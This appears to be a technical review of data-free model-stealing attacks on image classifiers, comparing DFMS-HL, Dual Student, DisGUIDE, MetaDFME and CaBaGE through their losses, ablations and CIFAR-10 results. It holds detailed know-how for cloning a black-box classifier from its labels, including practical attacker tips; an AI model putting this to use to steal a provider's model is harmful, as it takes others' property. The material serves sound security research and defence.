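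In the original version of the diversity loss, from *DeGAN*, Addepalli and colleagues guard against this by adding an entropy loss on each image, $-\sum_k y_k \log y_k$, where $y$ holds the classifier's probabilities. The entropy loss penalises images that the classifier is unsure about. With equal weights on the two losses, a balanced batch of confident predictions scores $0 - 2.30 = -2.30$, while a batch of wholly unsure ones scores $2.30 - 2.30 = 0$. The probabilities also come from the classifier that the user wants to distil, so the diversity loss measures balance in that classifier's own predictions. DFMS-HL drops the per-image loss and takes its probabilities from the clone.

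On CIFAR-10 this seems to do little harm. In the class counts that Sanyal and colleagues show, the trained generator's images are spread evenly across the classes. One likely reason is that training on hard labels pushes the clone towards confident predictions, so batches on which it is wholly unsure should become rare after the early stages.

Images on which the clone is uncertain may also be good queries. Liu and colleagues tested a variant that computes each image's negative entropy before averaging. This variant reaches its minimum only when the clone is uncertain about *every* image, which is the opposite of what the per-image loss in *DeGAN* encourages. It still trained good clones, though the original loss did better. So did a third variant that counts the clone's top-1 classes in the batch. These clones learned from soft labels, so the result may not hold for hard labels.

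### Results on CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues tested several kinds of proxy data. The 40 CIFAR-100 classes below include furniture, flowers, trees, food containers and landscapes, but no animals or vehicles. The set of ten is a random subset of these 40 classes: plate, rose, castle, keyboard, house, forest, road, television, bottle and wardrobe. The victim is a ResNet-34 with 95.59% accuracy, and the clone is a smaller ResNet-18.

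| Proxy data | Clone's accuracy, hard labels, 8 million queries | Clone's accuracy, soft labels, 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |
| 10 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| SVHN | 84.83% | not reported |
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |

(The paper gives the SVHN experiment's victim as a ResNet-34 in one place and a ResNet-18 in another.)

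House numbers, drawn shapes and photographs from ten classes all gave about 85%, and CelebA faces gave 85.82%. Only the 40-class set did much better, so the subject of the proxy images seems to matter less than their variety. Quantity may matter too, because CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, which gives the 40-class set 20,000 photographs and the ten-class set 5,000.

With the better prior, the attack also lost less accuracy by seeing only labels. The two columns differ by 1.9 points with 40 classes and by 6.7 points with drawn shapes. Part of the difference may come from the larger query budget for soft labels, although Sanyal and colleagues found that the hard-label attack stopped improving at around 8 million queries.

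An attacker who has proxy images could also skip the generator and send the images directly to the victim. When Truong and colleagues tried this with soft labels, their best clone from SVHN images reached 66.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues got only 36.9%. DFMS-HL reached 84.83% with SVHN images, even though top-1 labels provide less information per query. The generator therefore makes a large difference when the proxy images come from SVHN.

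The case is weaker for CIFAR-100. Truong and colleagues reached 93.5% by sending its images directly to the victim, slightly more than DFMS-HL's 92.06%, but their attacker had soft labels and could use all 100 classes, while DFMS-HL left out the 60 closest to CIFAR-10. A fairer comparison uses a smaller AlexNet victim with 82.5% accuracy. Knockoff Nets, which also sends proxy images directly, produced a clone with 65.70% accuracy from the remaining 40 classes and 46.60% from the ten. DFMS-HL reached 76.02% and 71.36%, even though it saw only labels and Knockoff Nets saw probabilities. The generator helped most when the attacker had few photographs.

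The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's architecture, but weaker clone architectures are less accurate. Against a ResNet-18 victim, with ten CIFAR-100 classes as proxy data, a GoogleNet clone reached 84.50%, a ResNet-18 clone 83.37%, a VGG-11 clone 74.59%, and the smallest clone, a halved AlexNet, 62.64%. The attack took about five hours on one high-end consumer graphics card.

*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, from a second group, reports a lower figure of 79.61% for DFMS-HL in its own rerun and compares it with the published 85.92%. But the published figure is for a ResNet-18 victim, and the rerun used a ResNet-34. The closer match is 84.51%, about five points above the rerun, even though the rerun had 20 million queries instead of 8 million. Small differences in the attack's many stages could add up to a gap like this.

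### Which parts matter

Sanyal and colleagues ran most of their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, with drawn shapes as proxies, an AlexNet victim and a clone with half as many filters. In this setup, the full attack produces a clone with 67.03% accuracy, compared with 80.18% for the victim.

Without the class-diversity loss, accuracy drops by about six points because the images stay skewed towards a few classes, much as they were when they came from the GAN. With the loss, the class counts become nearly uniform. If one class were missing entirely, accuracy would drop by more than six points, so the generator probably still makes a few images of every class without the loss.

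Stopping the discriminator's updates lowers the clone's accuracy more, to 57.06%, and within a few epochs the images degenerate into patterns that no longer resemble the shapes. This experiment may exaggerate the discriminator's value, because the discriminator is frozen rather than removed, and a generator can learn to exploit a frozen discriminator's errors. Liu and colleagues removed both the discriminator and the proxy data, and trained the generator with the diversity loss alone. With soft labels and 20 million queries, their clone reached 88.5% on CIFAR-10, only 1.1 points below the version with proxy data, and training took about a third of the time. They did not try this with hard labels, where the clone learns less from each image and a prior may help more.

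The most surprising ablation concerns the shapes themselves. To make a picture, a program fills a canvas of 100 × 100 pixels with a random colour and draws 50 triangles, rectangles, circles or ellipses on it at random places. It then blurs the picture and shrinks it to 32 × 32. In one variant the shapes are 20 to 50 pixels across, in the other 5 to 10. Against a ResNet-18 victim with about 93.7% accuracy, the choice between them changed the outcome enormously:

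| Drawn shapes | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large only | 80.34% |
| Small only | 56.30% |
| Half large, half small | 85.92% |

After shrinking, the large shapes are 6 to 16 pixels across and can look like an object in front of a background. The small ones are two or three pixels wide, so images made of them are mostly texture. The two sizes seem to complement each other. During training, the generator merges the shapes into smoother forms that look more like photographs of single objects.

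Colour made less difference. A first clone trained with grey pictures reached 44.57%, compared with 37.31% for coloured ones, and the victim spread the grey pictures more evenly over its classes. By the end of the attack, the lead shrank to about one point (67.03% against 65.84%). The later stages can evidently compensate for a weak first clone, within limits.

### Other attacks with proxy images

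Some attackers want a clone mainly to generate adversarial examples. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2022) built such an attack in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, published the same year as DFMS-HL. Like DFMS-HL, it uses a discriminator and proxy images. The proxy images were only 4,000 photographs, of birds in one experiment and of places in another.

They instead avoid class collapse by giving the generator a class name as an additional input and using a loss that requires the clone to classify the generated image as that class. The attacker can then request equal numbers of images from every class. As with DFMS-HL, the balance depends on how accurately the clone classifies the images.

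Sun and colleagues also argue that spreading images over the classes is not enough, because images far from a decision boundary reveal little about where it lies. They therefore add a loss equal to the difference between the clone's two highest scores. If the clone scores a generated image 5.0 for cat and 3.0 for dog, the loss is 2.0, and the generator lowers it by making the image more dog-like. Another loss varies which class comes second, so that the cat images approach all the boundaries around them, not just the one with dogs.

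They measure the share of adversarial examples that fool the victim rather than the clone's accuracy, so their numbers are not comparable with those of DFMS-HL. Against a CIFAR-10 victim that returns only labels, the basic generator achieved 10.16%. The discriminator raised this to 24.73%, and the two other losses together raised it to 75.00%. With the victim's probabilities, the full attack reached 77.54%, less than three points higher than with labels alone. DaST, which uses no proxy images, reached 19.34% with labels.

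A follow-up, *STDatav2* (2025), also trains the clone directly on the proxy images, so that it has something else to learn from if the generator collapses. Wang and Luan describe another descendant of DFMS-HL, DFMS-DG, which generates its queries with a denoising diffusion GAN to get more varied and realistic images. This type of model combines a GAN with the gradual noise removal of diffusion models.

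### Is this data-free?

Sanyal and colleagues call every version of their attack data-free, from the one using drawn shapes to the one using 20,000 photographs. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* argues that even the shapes break "the truly data-free setting". *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) rules out natural data, a standard that permits the shapes but not images of house numbers.

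*Model-Guardian* (2025), a paper on defences, sorts attacks by what the attacker sends to the victim. Proxy-data attacks send images from public datasets, and data-free attacks send images from a generator. The paper classes DFMS-HL as data-free, which is nearly right. Some proxy images do reach the victim, because the first clone trains on a mix that includes them, but they make up less than 1% of the 8.1 million queries. The definition of Pei and colleagues allows only generated samples, so it would exclude DFMS-HL.

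Addepalli and colleagues are more cautious in *DeGAN*, an earlier paper that shares two authors with DFMS-HL. They present proxy data as a way to bridge the gap between data-free methods, which they say "over-constrain the problem setting", and methods that need some or all of the training data. This description also fits the versions of DFMS-HL that use photographs well.

Proxy photographs also differ in how closely they resemble the victim's training data. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 are both subsets of one collection of 80 million small images from the web. Removing the animals and vehicles from CIFAR-100 removes the overlap in classes, but the remaining pictures still have the same size and origin, and still show one object in the middle of the frame. A real attacker would rarely find proxies that match a company's private data so closely. The theory in *MISLEADER* (2025), another paper on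 defences, suggests that such a match matters, because its upper bound on a data-free clone's shortfall grows with the distance between the generated images and the real ones. The 92.06% is therefore best read as the result of a proxy-data attack with unusually good proxies, not as a data-free result.

Drawn shapes, by contrast, contain no photographs, cost nothing and are available to anyone, so excluding them has little practical point. They do depend on the researchers' judgement about which shapes to draw, and the step from 56.30% to 85.92% shows how much that judgement can matter. Sanyal and colleagues could compare their variants on CIFAR-10's test images, which a real attacker wouldn't have, but the attacker could still make some of these choices from the victim's answers alone. For example, the victim spread grey pictures more evenly over its classes than coloured ones, which already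 indicated that grey pictures would work better.

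## Dual Student, DisGUIDE and MetaDFME: generators trained on disagreement between clones

DFMS-HL spreads its images over the classes and keeps them close to the proxy images, but none of its losses steers the generator towards images that the clone still gets wrong. MAZE and DFME do this by maximizing the difference between clone and victim, but that loss depends on the victim's probabilities. Two attacks from 2023, Dual Student and DisGUIDE, instead train two clones on hard labels and steer the generator towards images on which the clones disagree. The attacker can measure this disagreement without querying the victim, and neither attack needs proxy images. A later attack, MetaDFME, builds on DisGUIDE and tries to keep the clones' accuracy from fluctuating during training.

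### A second clone in place of the victim

In *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues start from the same game as MAZE and DFME. With two clones, $C^{(1)}$ and $C^{(2)}$, the ideal generator would maximise the sum of their distances from the victim $V$. That still takes the victim's gradients. The triangle inequality offers a way round this, because the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third:

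$$\left\|C^{(1)}(x) - C^{(2)}(x)\right\| \;\le\; \left\|C^{(1)}(x) - V(x)\right\| + \left\|C^{(2)}(x) - V(x)\right\|.$$

If the clones are a distance $D$ apart on some image, at least one of them is $D/2$ or more from the victim. The attacker owns both clones, so it can compute the exact gradient of the distance between them by backpropagation. The generator is therefore trained to maximise this distance, the victim labels the resulting images, and both clones train on the labelled images. Dual Student trains the clones on five new batches for each update of the generator.

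Suppose a victim knows three classes: cat, dog and deer. On a generated image, the first clone gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Adding up the absolute differences gives a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0. The attacker doesn't know the victim's label yet, but can work out what each possible label would mean:

| Victim's label | First clone's distance from it | Second clone's distance from it | Sum |
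|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| dog | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| deer | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Whatever the victim answers, at least one clone has named the wrong class and will learn from the label.

Smaller disagreements are less useful. If one clone gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the other gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their distance is 0.6, yet both predict "cat", and the victim may well predict it too. At least one clone must still differ from the victim's output, though perhaps only in confidence. The distance is largest when the clones confidently predict different classes, and the generator's training favors these images most.

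### Errors that both clones share

The inequality allows the total error to be large even when the clones agree. Suppose both clones give an image 0.8 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.1 for deer, and the victim calls it a deer. Each clone is at a distance of 1.8 from the label, so the sum is 3.6, as large as in the worst row of the table. But the generator gets no reward for this image, because the distance between the clones is zero. It would get a higher reward for the earlier image, even if the victim called that one a cat or a dog and the total error was only 2.2. Training the generator to increase disagreement can therefore lead it away from the images on which the clones are most wrong.

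The clones are likely to share errors because they have the same architecture and train on the same images with the same labels. Apart from small numerical differences in the software, only their random starting weights differ. Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *DisGUIDE* that the clones could in theory agree completely on wrong predictions, which would stall the attack. This never happened in their experiments, and they suggest retraining as a remedy.

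Their results do suggest a milder form of the problem. Averaging the predictions of two models helps most when they make different mistakes. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, DisGUIDE's clones reached 87.33% accuracy individually and 87.93% with their predictions averaged, compared with 95.54% for the victim. The small gain suggests that the clones shared most of their remaining errors on real images, and disagreement can't direct the generator to shared errors.

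### How good the substitute gradient is

Beetham and colleagues tested the substitution using the victim's real gradients, which an attacker would not have. For each image, they computed the gradient the generator would follow if it could compare a clone with the victim directly. They then measured how far this true gradient was from the gradient of the clones' disagreement and from DFME's forward-difference estimate. The disagreement gradient was closer with both hard and soft labels, on generated images and on real CIFAR-10 test images.

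DFME's estimate is easy to beat, however. If both gradients have length 1, the distance between them is 0 when they point the same way, 1.41 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposite. A single random direction in 3,072 dimensions would give a distance of about 1.40 on average, even with the correct sign. A smaller distance shows that the disagreement gradient contains some information about the victim, but not that it is accurate.

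### Dual Student's results

Beetham and colleagues also ran DFME with hard labels for comparison. Both attacks had 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 2 million on the other datasets, including FashionMNIST (clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

| Dataset | Victim's accuracy | DFME, hard labels | Dual Student, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.66% | 97.85% | 99.25% |
| FashionMNIST | 93.84% | 48.91% | 80.53% |
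| GTSRB | 97.21% | 85.69% | 93.20% |
| SVHN | 96.20% | 93.87% | 95.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 68.40% | 78.72% |

DFME still partly works because the clone's own output changes with each nudge, so the generator can learn which images make the clone less sure of the victim's answer. Beetham and colleagues also replaced DFME's loss to make the comparison fairer. Cross-entropy produced a clone with 56.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A multi-margin loss, which only requires the victim's top-1 class to outscore the others by a set margin, produced the 68.40% in the table.

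Dual Student did not beat DFMS-HL on CIFAR-10. In the same experiments, DFMS-HL reached 79.61%, about five points below its published result. Combining the two attacks worked better. Beetham and colleagues took a finished DFMS-HL clone, added an untrained second clone and an untrained generator, and continued with Dual Student for another million queries. This improved the DFMS-HL clone from 79.61% to 85.06%. The same procedure improved the published DFMS-HL clone of a ResNet-18 victim from 85.92% to 88.46%.

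They attribute the improvement to the fact that DFMS-HL has no loss that rewards disagreement with the victim. This is plausible, but a fairer comparison would give DFMS-HL another million queries and the same learning rate, because restarting training with new settings can raise accuracy on its own.

A better match on difficult images should also produce better adversarial examples, but the evidence for this is mixed. Beetham and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which alters an image in several small steps, and limited each pixel's change to 3/255 of its range. These are the success rates against the CIFAR-10 victim when any wrong answer counts:

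| Source of the gradients | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The victim itself | 96.78% |
| DFMS-HL clone fine-tuned with Dual Student, hard labels | 73.08% |
| DFMS-HL clone, hard labels | 72.40% |
| Dual Student clone, hard labels | 62.21% |
| A separate model trained on the victim's training data | 55.01% |
| DFME clone, hard labels | 54.71% |

Dual Student's clone was less than one point behind DFMS-HL's in accuracy but ten points behind on this measure. It still did better than a model trained on the victim's own data, which suggests that a clone trained on millions of labels learns something about the victim's particular errors as well as the classification task.

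Beetham and colleagues also tried the attack without telling the attacker how many classes the victim has. The clones began with no classes and gained an output each time the victim returned a new label. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.95%, about four points lower than when the attacker knew the number of classes.

### DisGUIDE's loss

DisGUIDE measures disagreement with the standard deviation of the clones' probabilities, averaged over the $N$ images of a batch and the $K$ classes:

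$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = -\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{std}\left(C^{(1)}_k(x_i),\, C^{(2)}_k(x_i)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}.$$

Because of the minus sign, more disagreement gives a lower loss. For two numbers, the standard deviation is half their difference. In the three-class example above, the standard deviations are 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the disagreement loss is −0.167. With two clones, this loss is Dual Student's distance multiplied by a constant, if both methods use probabilities. The standard deviation also works for three or more clones, though Rosenthal and colleagues tested only two.

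The second term is the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL, computed from the average predictions of both clones. Dual Student has no such term, so its generator could fill whole batches with images on which the clones disagree about cats and dogs.

Rosenthal and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, which gives class diversity more influence than such a small weight suggests. With ten classes, the disagreement loss can't fall below −0.1, even when the clones are certain of different classes on every image. A missing class adds 0.11 to the class-diversity loss, or about 0.02 after multiplying by $\lambda$, which is a fifth of the disagreement loss's range.

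The disagreement loss also stops the generator from satisfying the class-diversity loss with images that leave the clones unsure. Two clones that are both completely unsure about an image agree, so the image produces no disagreement.

### Replay memory

The other main difference from Dual Student is a *replay memory*, modelled on that of Kariyappa and colleagues. DisGUIDE stores up to a million images with the victim's labels, and once the memory is full, each new image replaces the oldest one. In each round, the attacker:

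1. updates the generator once, without queries;
2. makes 256 new images, gets the victim's labels and adds them to the memory;
3. trains both clones on the new images;
4. trains both clones on three more batches, drawn at random from the memory.

DisGUIDE thus uses each image about four times but queries the victim with it only once. This also lets the clones keep up with the generator using fewer queries. Beetham and colleagues varied the number of new batches per generator update with soft labels on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 66.59% with one batch, 91.34% with five and 76.05% with ten. The clones seem to need several training steps between changes to the generator, but not too many. DisGUIDE gives them four steps and queries the victim in only one, so the same query budget allows five times as many generator updates as in Dual Student.

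Replaying more batches per round raised accuracy, with diminishing returns. In tests with soft labels and 8 million queries, one replayed batch per round gave 92.3% accuracy in 7 hours, three gave 93.4% in 11.2 hours, and five gave 93.7% in 15.2 hours. Enlarging the memory from 50,000 images to a million raised accuracy only from 93.06% to 93.36%. The extra training steps therefore seem more important than how long the memory keeps each image.

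Replay can matter much more when queries are scarce. *CaBaGe*, a later attack by the same lead author, includes reruns of DisGUIDE with hard labels and small budgets. Against an AlexNet victim on MNIST, with 25,000 queries, raising the number of replayed batches from three to twelve raised accuracy from 18.11% to 74.10%. With 250,000 queries against a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the same change raised accuracy only from 18.05% to 22.04%. Replay reuses images the victim has already labelled, so it can't make up for gaps in what those images cover. Both versions of DisGUIDE draw stored images at random, whereas *CaBaGe* balances the classes.

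### DisGUIDE's results

With 8 million hard labels on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE's averaged clones reached 87.93% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.74 points over five runs. DisGUIDE needed an average of 4.02 million queries, with a wide interval of ±1.43 million, to match the 84.51% that DFMS-HL reached with drawn shapes. That average is about half of DFMS-HL's budget. DisGUIDE did substantially better with 8 million soft labels, reaching 93.36%.

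DisGUIDE also beat Dual Student by nine points with 40% of the queries. The two attacks measure disagreement in almost the same way, so most of that gap probably comes from the class-diversity loss, the replay memory and the training settings. DisGUIDE also turns an eighth of the generated images grey, an idea taken from DFMS-HL, and this smaller addition may also have helped. Without it, accuracy was 85.54% ± 2.47, an interval that overlaps with the full method's, so the benefit is uncertain.

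The generated images look nothing like animals or vehicles, yet a clone can evidently learn from them to recognise real cats, as long as the labels reveal enough about the victim's decision boundaries.

### Accuracy swings and when to stop

In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) reran DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10 with hard labels and a budget of 10 million queries, and tested the clones on real images throughout the attack. Accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million.

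They attribute these swings to the generator. Each update changes the kind of images it makes, so the clones keep adapting to new images and partly forget the old ones. An attacker with real test images could save copies of the clones during training and keep the best. Without test images, the attacker can only check the clones against the victim's labels for generated images, and good results on those don't guarantee good results on photographs. *Learning to Retain while Acquiring* (Patel, Mopuri and Qiu, 2023) had already described the same problem for data-free distillation with full access to the original model.

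The two measurements exaggerate the usual risk because both were taken during dips in accuracy, the first an extreme one. DisGUIDE's mean accuracy was 73.40% over the quarter of the budget that includes the 7.4 million mark, and 80.94% over the last quarter.

An attacker can also reduce this instability by finishing the planned training. Rosenthal and colleagues multiply the clones' learning rate by 0.3 after 40% of the budget and again after 80%, and the smaller training steps near the end leave less room for accuracy to swing. In their five runs, the clones' best accuracy at any point averaged 88.94%, one point above the final 87.93%. Instability matters more for an attacker who can't choose when to stop, for example because the provider blocks the account.

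### MetaDFME's slow-moving generator

MetaDFME, the attack that Nguyen and colleagues propose, keeps DisGUIDE's two clones, its losses and its replay memory. It changes how the generator learns. Each round has six steps:

1. Make a copy of the generator.
2. Train the copy for two steps on the disagreement and class-diversity losses. This takes no queries.
3. Move the original generator part of the way towards the copy.
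4. Use the copy to make a batch of images, and send them to the victim.
5. Train the clones on the new labels and on batches from the replay memory.
6. Discard the copy and begin again from the original.

Step 3 uses the update

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G + \epsilon\left(\hat{\theta}_G - \theta_G\right),$$

where $\theta_G$ holds the original's weights, $\hat{\theta}_G$ holds the copy's and $\epsilon$ sets how far to move. Take a single weight of 1.00 and let $\epsilon$ be 0.1. If two steps of training bring the copy's weight to 1.30, the original moves only to 1.03, and the next copy starts from there. If the clones have changed by then and pull the new copy down to 0.83, the original goes back to 1.01. Changes that suit only one round mostly cancel out, while changes that help in every round accumulate. The copy can still adapt to the clones' current weaknesses, but it always starts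 from a generator that has barely moved.

This update is called *Reptile*. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) introduced it in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* to find starting weights from which a network can learn a new task quickly. MetaDFME in effect treats the clones of each round as a new task. Fang, Mo and colleagues (2021) had already trained a generator this way in *Up to 100× Faster Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, with a few steps of adaptation followed by a Reptile update. They had full access to the model they were distilling, and they wanted to make training faster rather than more stable.

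The number of steps in the copy's training should matter. Nichol and colleagues show that, for small steps of ordinary gradient descent, the average Reptile gradient after $k$ steps is approximately

$$k\,\bar{g} - \tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)\,\alpha\,\bar{h}.$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the gradient of the average loss, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\bar{h}$ is a vector that makes gradients from different batches point in more similar directions. With one step, the $\bar{h}$ term is zero and Reptile reduces to ordinary training. With two steps the expression is $2\bar{g} - \alpha\bar{h}$, and with five it is $5\bar{g} - 10\alpha\bar{h}$.

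Nguyen and colleagues tried all three values on CIFAR-10:

| Steps of adaptation | Final accuracy | Duration of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.00% | 3.7 hours |
| 2 | 85.24% | 4.4 hours |
| 5 | 83.22% | 6.5 hours |

One step did about as well as DisGUIDE, which reached 81.82% in their rerun. This fits the theory, but they also report that the three accuracy curves differ little throughout the attack, so the gaps in the table may partly reflect where each curve happened to end. If one step is almost as stable as two, the benefit may come mainly from moving the generator slowly and less from meta-learning.

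Nguyen and colleagues do not determine what the original generator learns. They call the lasting features of its images "meta-representations" and say more work is needed to find out what these are and whether every dataset has them.

### How much steadier the clones become

With 10 million hard labels on CIFAR-10, MetaDFME reached 85.24% accuracy, 3.42 points more than DisGUIDE in the same experiments. Nguyen and colleagues also divided the budget into quarters and averaged the accuracy over each:

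| Part of the query budget | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90% ± 3.48 | 54.39% ± 5.50 |
| Second quarter | 61.20% ± 2.01 | 76.37% ± 0.46 |
| Third quarter | 73.40% ± 0.80 | 81.52% ± 0.25 |
| Last quarter | 80.94% ± 0.73 | 82.95% ± 0.35 |

MetaDFME's advantage is largest in the middle of the attack. DisGUIDE then narrows the gap to two points in the last quarter. MetaDFME's final 85.24% is more than two points above its average for that quarter, so it may partly reflect when the attack happened to stop. MetaDFME therefore helps an attacker who may have to stop halfway more than one who can use the whole budget.

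The figures after the ± signs are 95% confidence intervals for the averages. If an attacker stops at a random moment, the clone's accuracy can fall in a wider range. Nguyen and colleagues tested the clones every 200 rounds, or about every 51,000 queries, which gives 49 tests per quarter in each run. The standard deviation of the individual results is therefore at least 3.5 times the figure after the ± sign. For the third quarter, that is at least 2.8 points for DisGUIDE and 0.9 for MetaDFME. MetaDFME is clearly steadier by this measure too, except in the first quarter, when its accuracy varied more than DisGUIDE's. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator is still searching for lasting features at that stage.

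The gap between the two attacks varies on easier datasets. On SVHN, with 2 million queries, MetaDFME reached 95.66% and DisGUIDE 95.40%, which is almost level. On MNIST, with 1.2 million queries, MetaDFME reached 90.26% and DisGUIDE 79.96%, against a victim with an unusually low accuracy of 95.06%. MetaDFME's average on MNIST fell slightly after the second quarter of the queries, from 91.25% to 90.41%, so the later queries made the clones' accuracy steadier but did not raise it.

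Research on distillation offers other ways to limit forgetting. *Momentum Adversarial Distillation* (2022) adds a second generator, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's past weights, and trains the student on images from both. In a theft, the attacker would have to pay for labels on the second generator's images as well. The method of Patel and colleagues would suit an attacker better, because it can reuse stored images and labels. It takes a trial step on the new images and then measures the loss on old ones:

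$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}\left(\theta - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)\right) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta).$$

The last term rewards the student for learning from new images in ways that also help with old ones. Ordinary replay adds the two losses without this term, so a step that improves the student on one set of images can make it worse on the other.

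### The range of the pixel values

The rerun of DisGUIDE ended at 81.82% with 10 million queries, six points below the 87.93% that Rosenthal and colleagues report for 8 million. MetaDFME's 85.24% is also below the published DisGUIDE result. One possible reason is how the victim's inputs are scaled.

The generator's last layer produces pixel values between −1 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues found that Rosenthal and colleagues had scaled the victim's datasets to the same range without stating this in their paper. With this scaling, generated images fall within the victim's training range. If the victim had instead trained on values from 0 to 1, half of the generator's range would fall outside the training range. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an attacker can rarely know the exact range, so they left out the scaling in all their experiments, including the reruns.

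The mismatch may matter a great deal. In the same experiments, DFME reached only 59.09% on CIFAR-10 with 30 million soft labels, although Truong and colleagues had reached 88.1% with 20 million. But Nguyen and colleagues did not test the effect of the scaling alone, and other settings changed too. They give the clones' initial learning rate as 0.1, whereas Rosenthal and colleagues used 0.3. For the generator they list 0.1, a thousand times the 0.0001 in the original DisGUIDE. If they used that rate for the DisGUIDE rerun as well as for MetaDFME, the generator would have changed much faster than its designers intended, which could explain some of the swings.

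Rosenthal and colleagues also tested whether knowing how the provider normalises pixel values helps the attacker. With 8 million soft labels, accuracy was 93.45% with this knowledge and 93.36% without it. The difference is negligible, but the generated images may already have had the right range in both cases, and the test did not cover hard labels.

The original setup may be more realistic for a commercial service. Customers normally upload image files with pixel values from 0 to 255, and the provider converts these to the range the classifier needs. An attacker can stretch the generator's output to fill the range from 0 to 255 without knowing how that conversion works.

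## CaBaGE: balancing classes in the queries and in memory

DisGUIDE and MetaDFME use the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL to spread their images over the classes. The attacker computes this loss from the clones' predictions, before the victim labels the images, so it balances the classes that the clones predict, which may differ from those the victim returns. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge this when describing DisGUIDE. Ideally the loss would use the victim's classes, but this is impossible with a black-box victim, and the clones may need some training before their predictions are a meaningful substitute.

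CaBaGE, a 2024 successor with the same lead author, keeps DisGUIDE's two clones and both generator losses. It adds more generators, a filter that balances the images by class before the attacker sends them, and a replay memory that balances them again after the victim labels them.

### How the two balances come apart

Suppose the clones confidently assign 25 images to each of ten classes in a batch of 250. The class-diversity loss is then at its minimum and gives the generator no gradient. But if the victim labels 20 of the 25 "deer" images as horses and agrees with the clones on everything else, the attacker receives 45 horse labels and only 5 deer labels.

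Liu and colleagues' attack, built on the class-diversity loss alone, gives an idea of how far queries usually are from perfect class balance. The CIFAR-10 victim's predictions for the attack's images had an entropy of 1.95, equivalent to seven equally common classes, while perfect balance across all ten would have given 2.30.

The clone was still accurate, so a victim's answers don't have to be perfectly balanced across classes. But the clone learned from soft labels, which make rare classes less of a problem.

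### Eight generators share each batch

In each round, CaBaGE's generators train on three batches of 250 images, and each of the eight generators makes about 31 of the images in a batch. *CaBaGE* describes class diversity as a goal that the generators share, so each one can specialise. If one generator makes too many cats, the others can make fewer. If two generators each cover a different five of the ten classes, each would score −1.61 alone, but together they would score −2.30, the best possible score for ten classes. The disagreement loss doesn't depend on how the attacker divides the batch, because it is computed separately for each image.

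The division also limits the damage if a generator collapses, because one collapsed generator spoils an eighth of the new images in CaBaGE, compared with all of them in DisGUIDE.

The extra generators add almost no running time because the total number of images stays the same. In a test on CIFAR-10, an attack with four generators took 241 seconds, slightly less than with one. Adding generators does not always improve accuracy, which on CIFAR-100 peaked at eight generators and fell slightly at sixteen.

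### Choosing 250 images out of 1,000

DisGUIDE sends the victim every image that it generates for training the clones. CaBaGE generates four times as many as it needs and chooses among them without using any queries:

1. The generators make 1,000 candidates.
2. Both clones classify every candidate. The attacker averages their probabilities to get a predicted class, and records how much they disagree.
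3. The attacker takes the same number of images from each predicted class, starting with those on which the clones disagree most. With ten known classes, that means 25 per class.
4. If a class has too few candidates, the attacker fills half of the empty places with the leftover images that have the highest disagreement, whatever their class. It fills the other half at random.

If the clones classify none of the 1,000 candidates as deer, for example, the other nine classes supply 225 images and 25 places remain. Twelve go to the images the clones disagree on most and thirteen to random ones.

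Unlike the class-diversity loss, the filter counts the top prediction for each image, so a batch can't pass as balanced just because the clones are unsure about it. Both still depend on the clones, so the filter can't prevent the mix-up between deer and horses described above.

The random images in step 4 may help with such errors. If both clones confidently misclassify some deer as horses, they agree, so the filter ranks those images low. A random draw could still send those images to the victim. But the attacker draws at random only to fill leftover places, so a batch that is perfectly balanced according to the clones' predictions contains hardly any random images.

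*Army of Thieves* (2024), a slightly earlier attack, also selects queries by disagreement, but among clones of different sizes and complexities. These should be less likely to share errors than CaBaGE's two clones, which have the same architecture.

### A separate memory for each class

The replay memory is the only part of CaBaGE that uses the victim's labels to balance the classes. DisGUIDE draws replay images at random, so a class that is rare among the victim's labels is equally rare in replay. CaBaGE instead keeps a separate store for each class and draws the same number of images from each.

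Suppose the victim has labelled one image in a hundred as a deer. A random draw of 250 images contains two or three deer on average, while a balanced draw over ten classes contains 25. CaBaGE replays twelve batches per round, so the clones train on 300 deer images instead of about 30. If the store is small, many of these will be repeats, which don't add any new kinds of deer to the training data.

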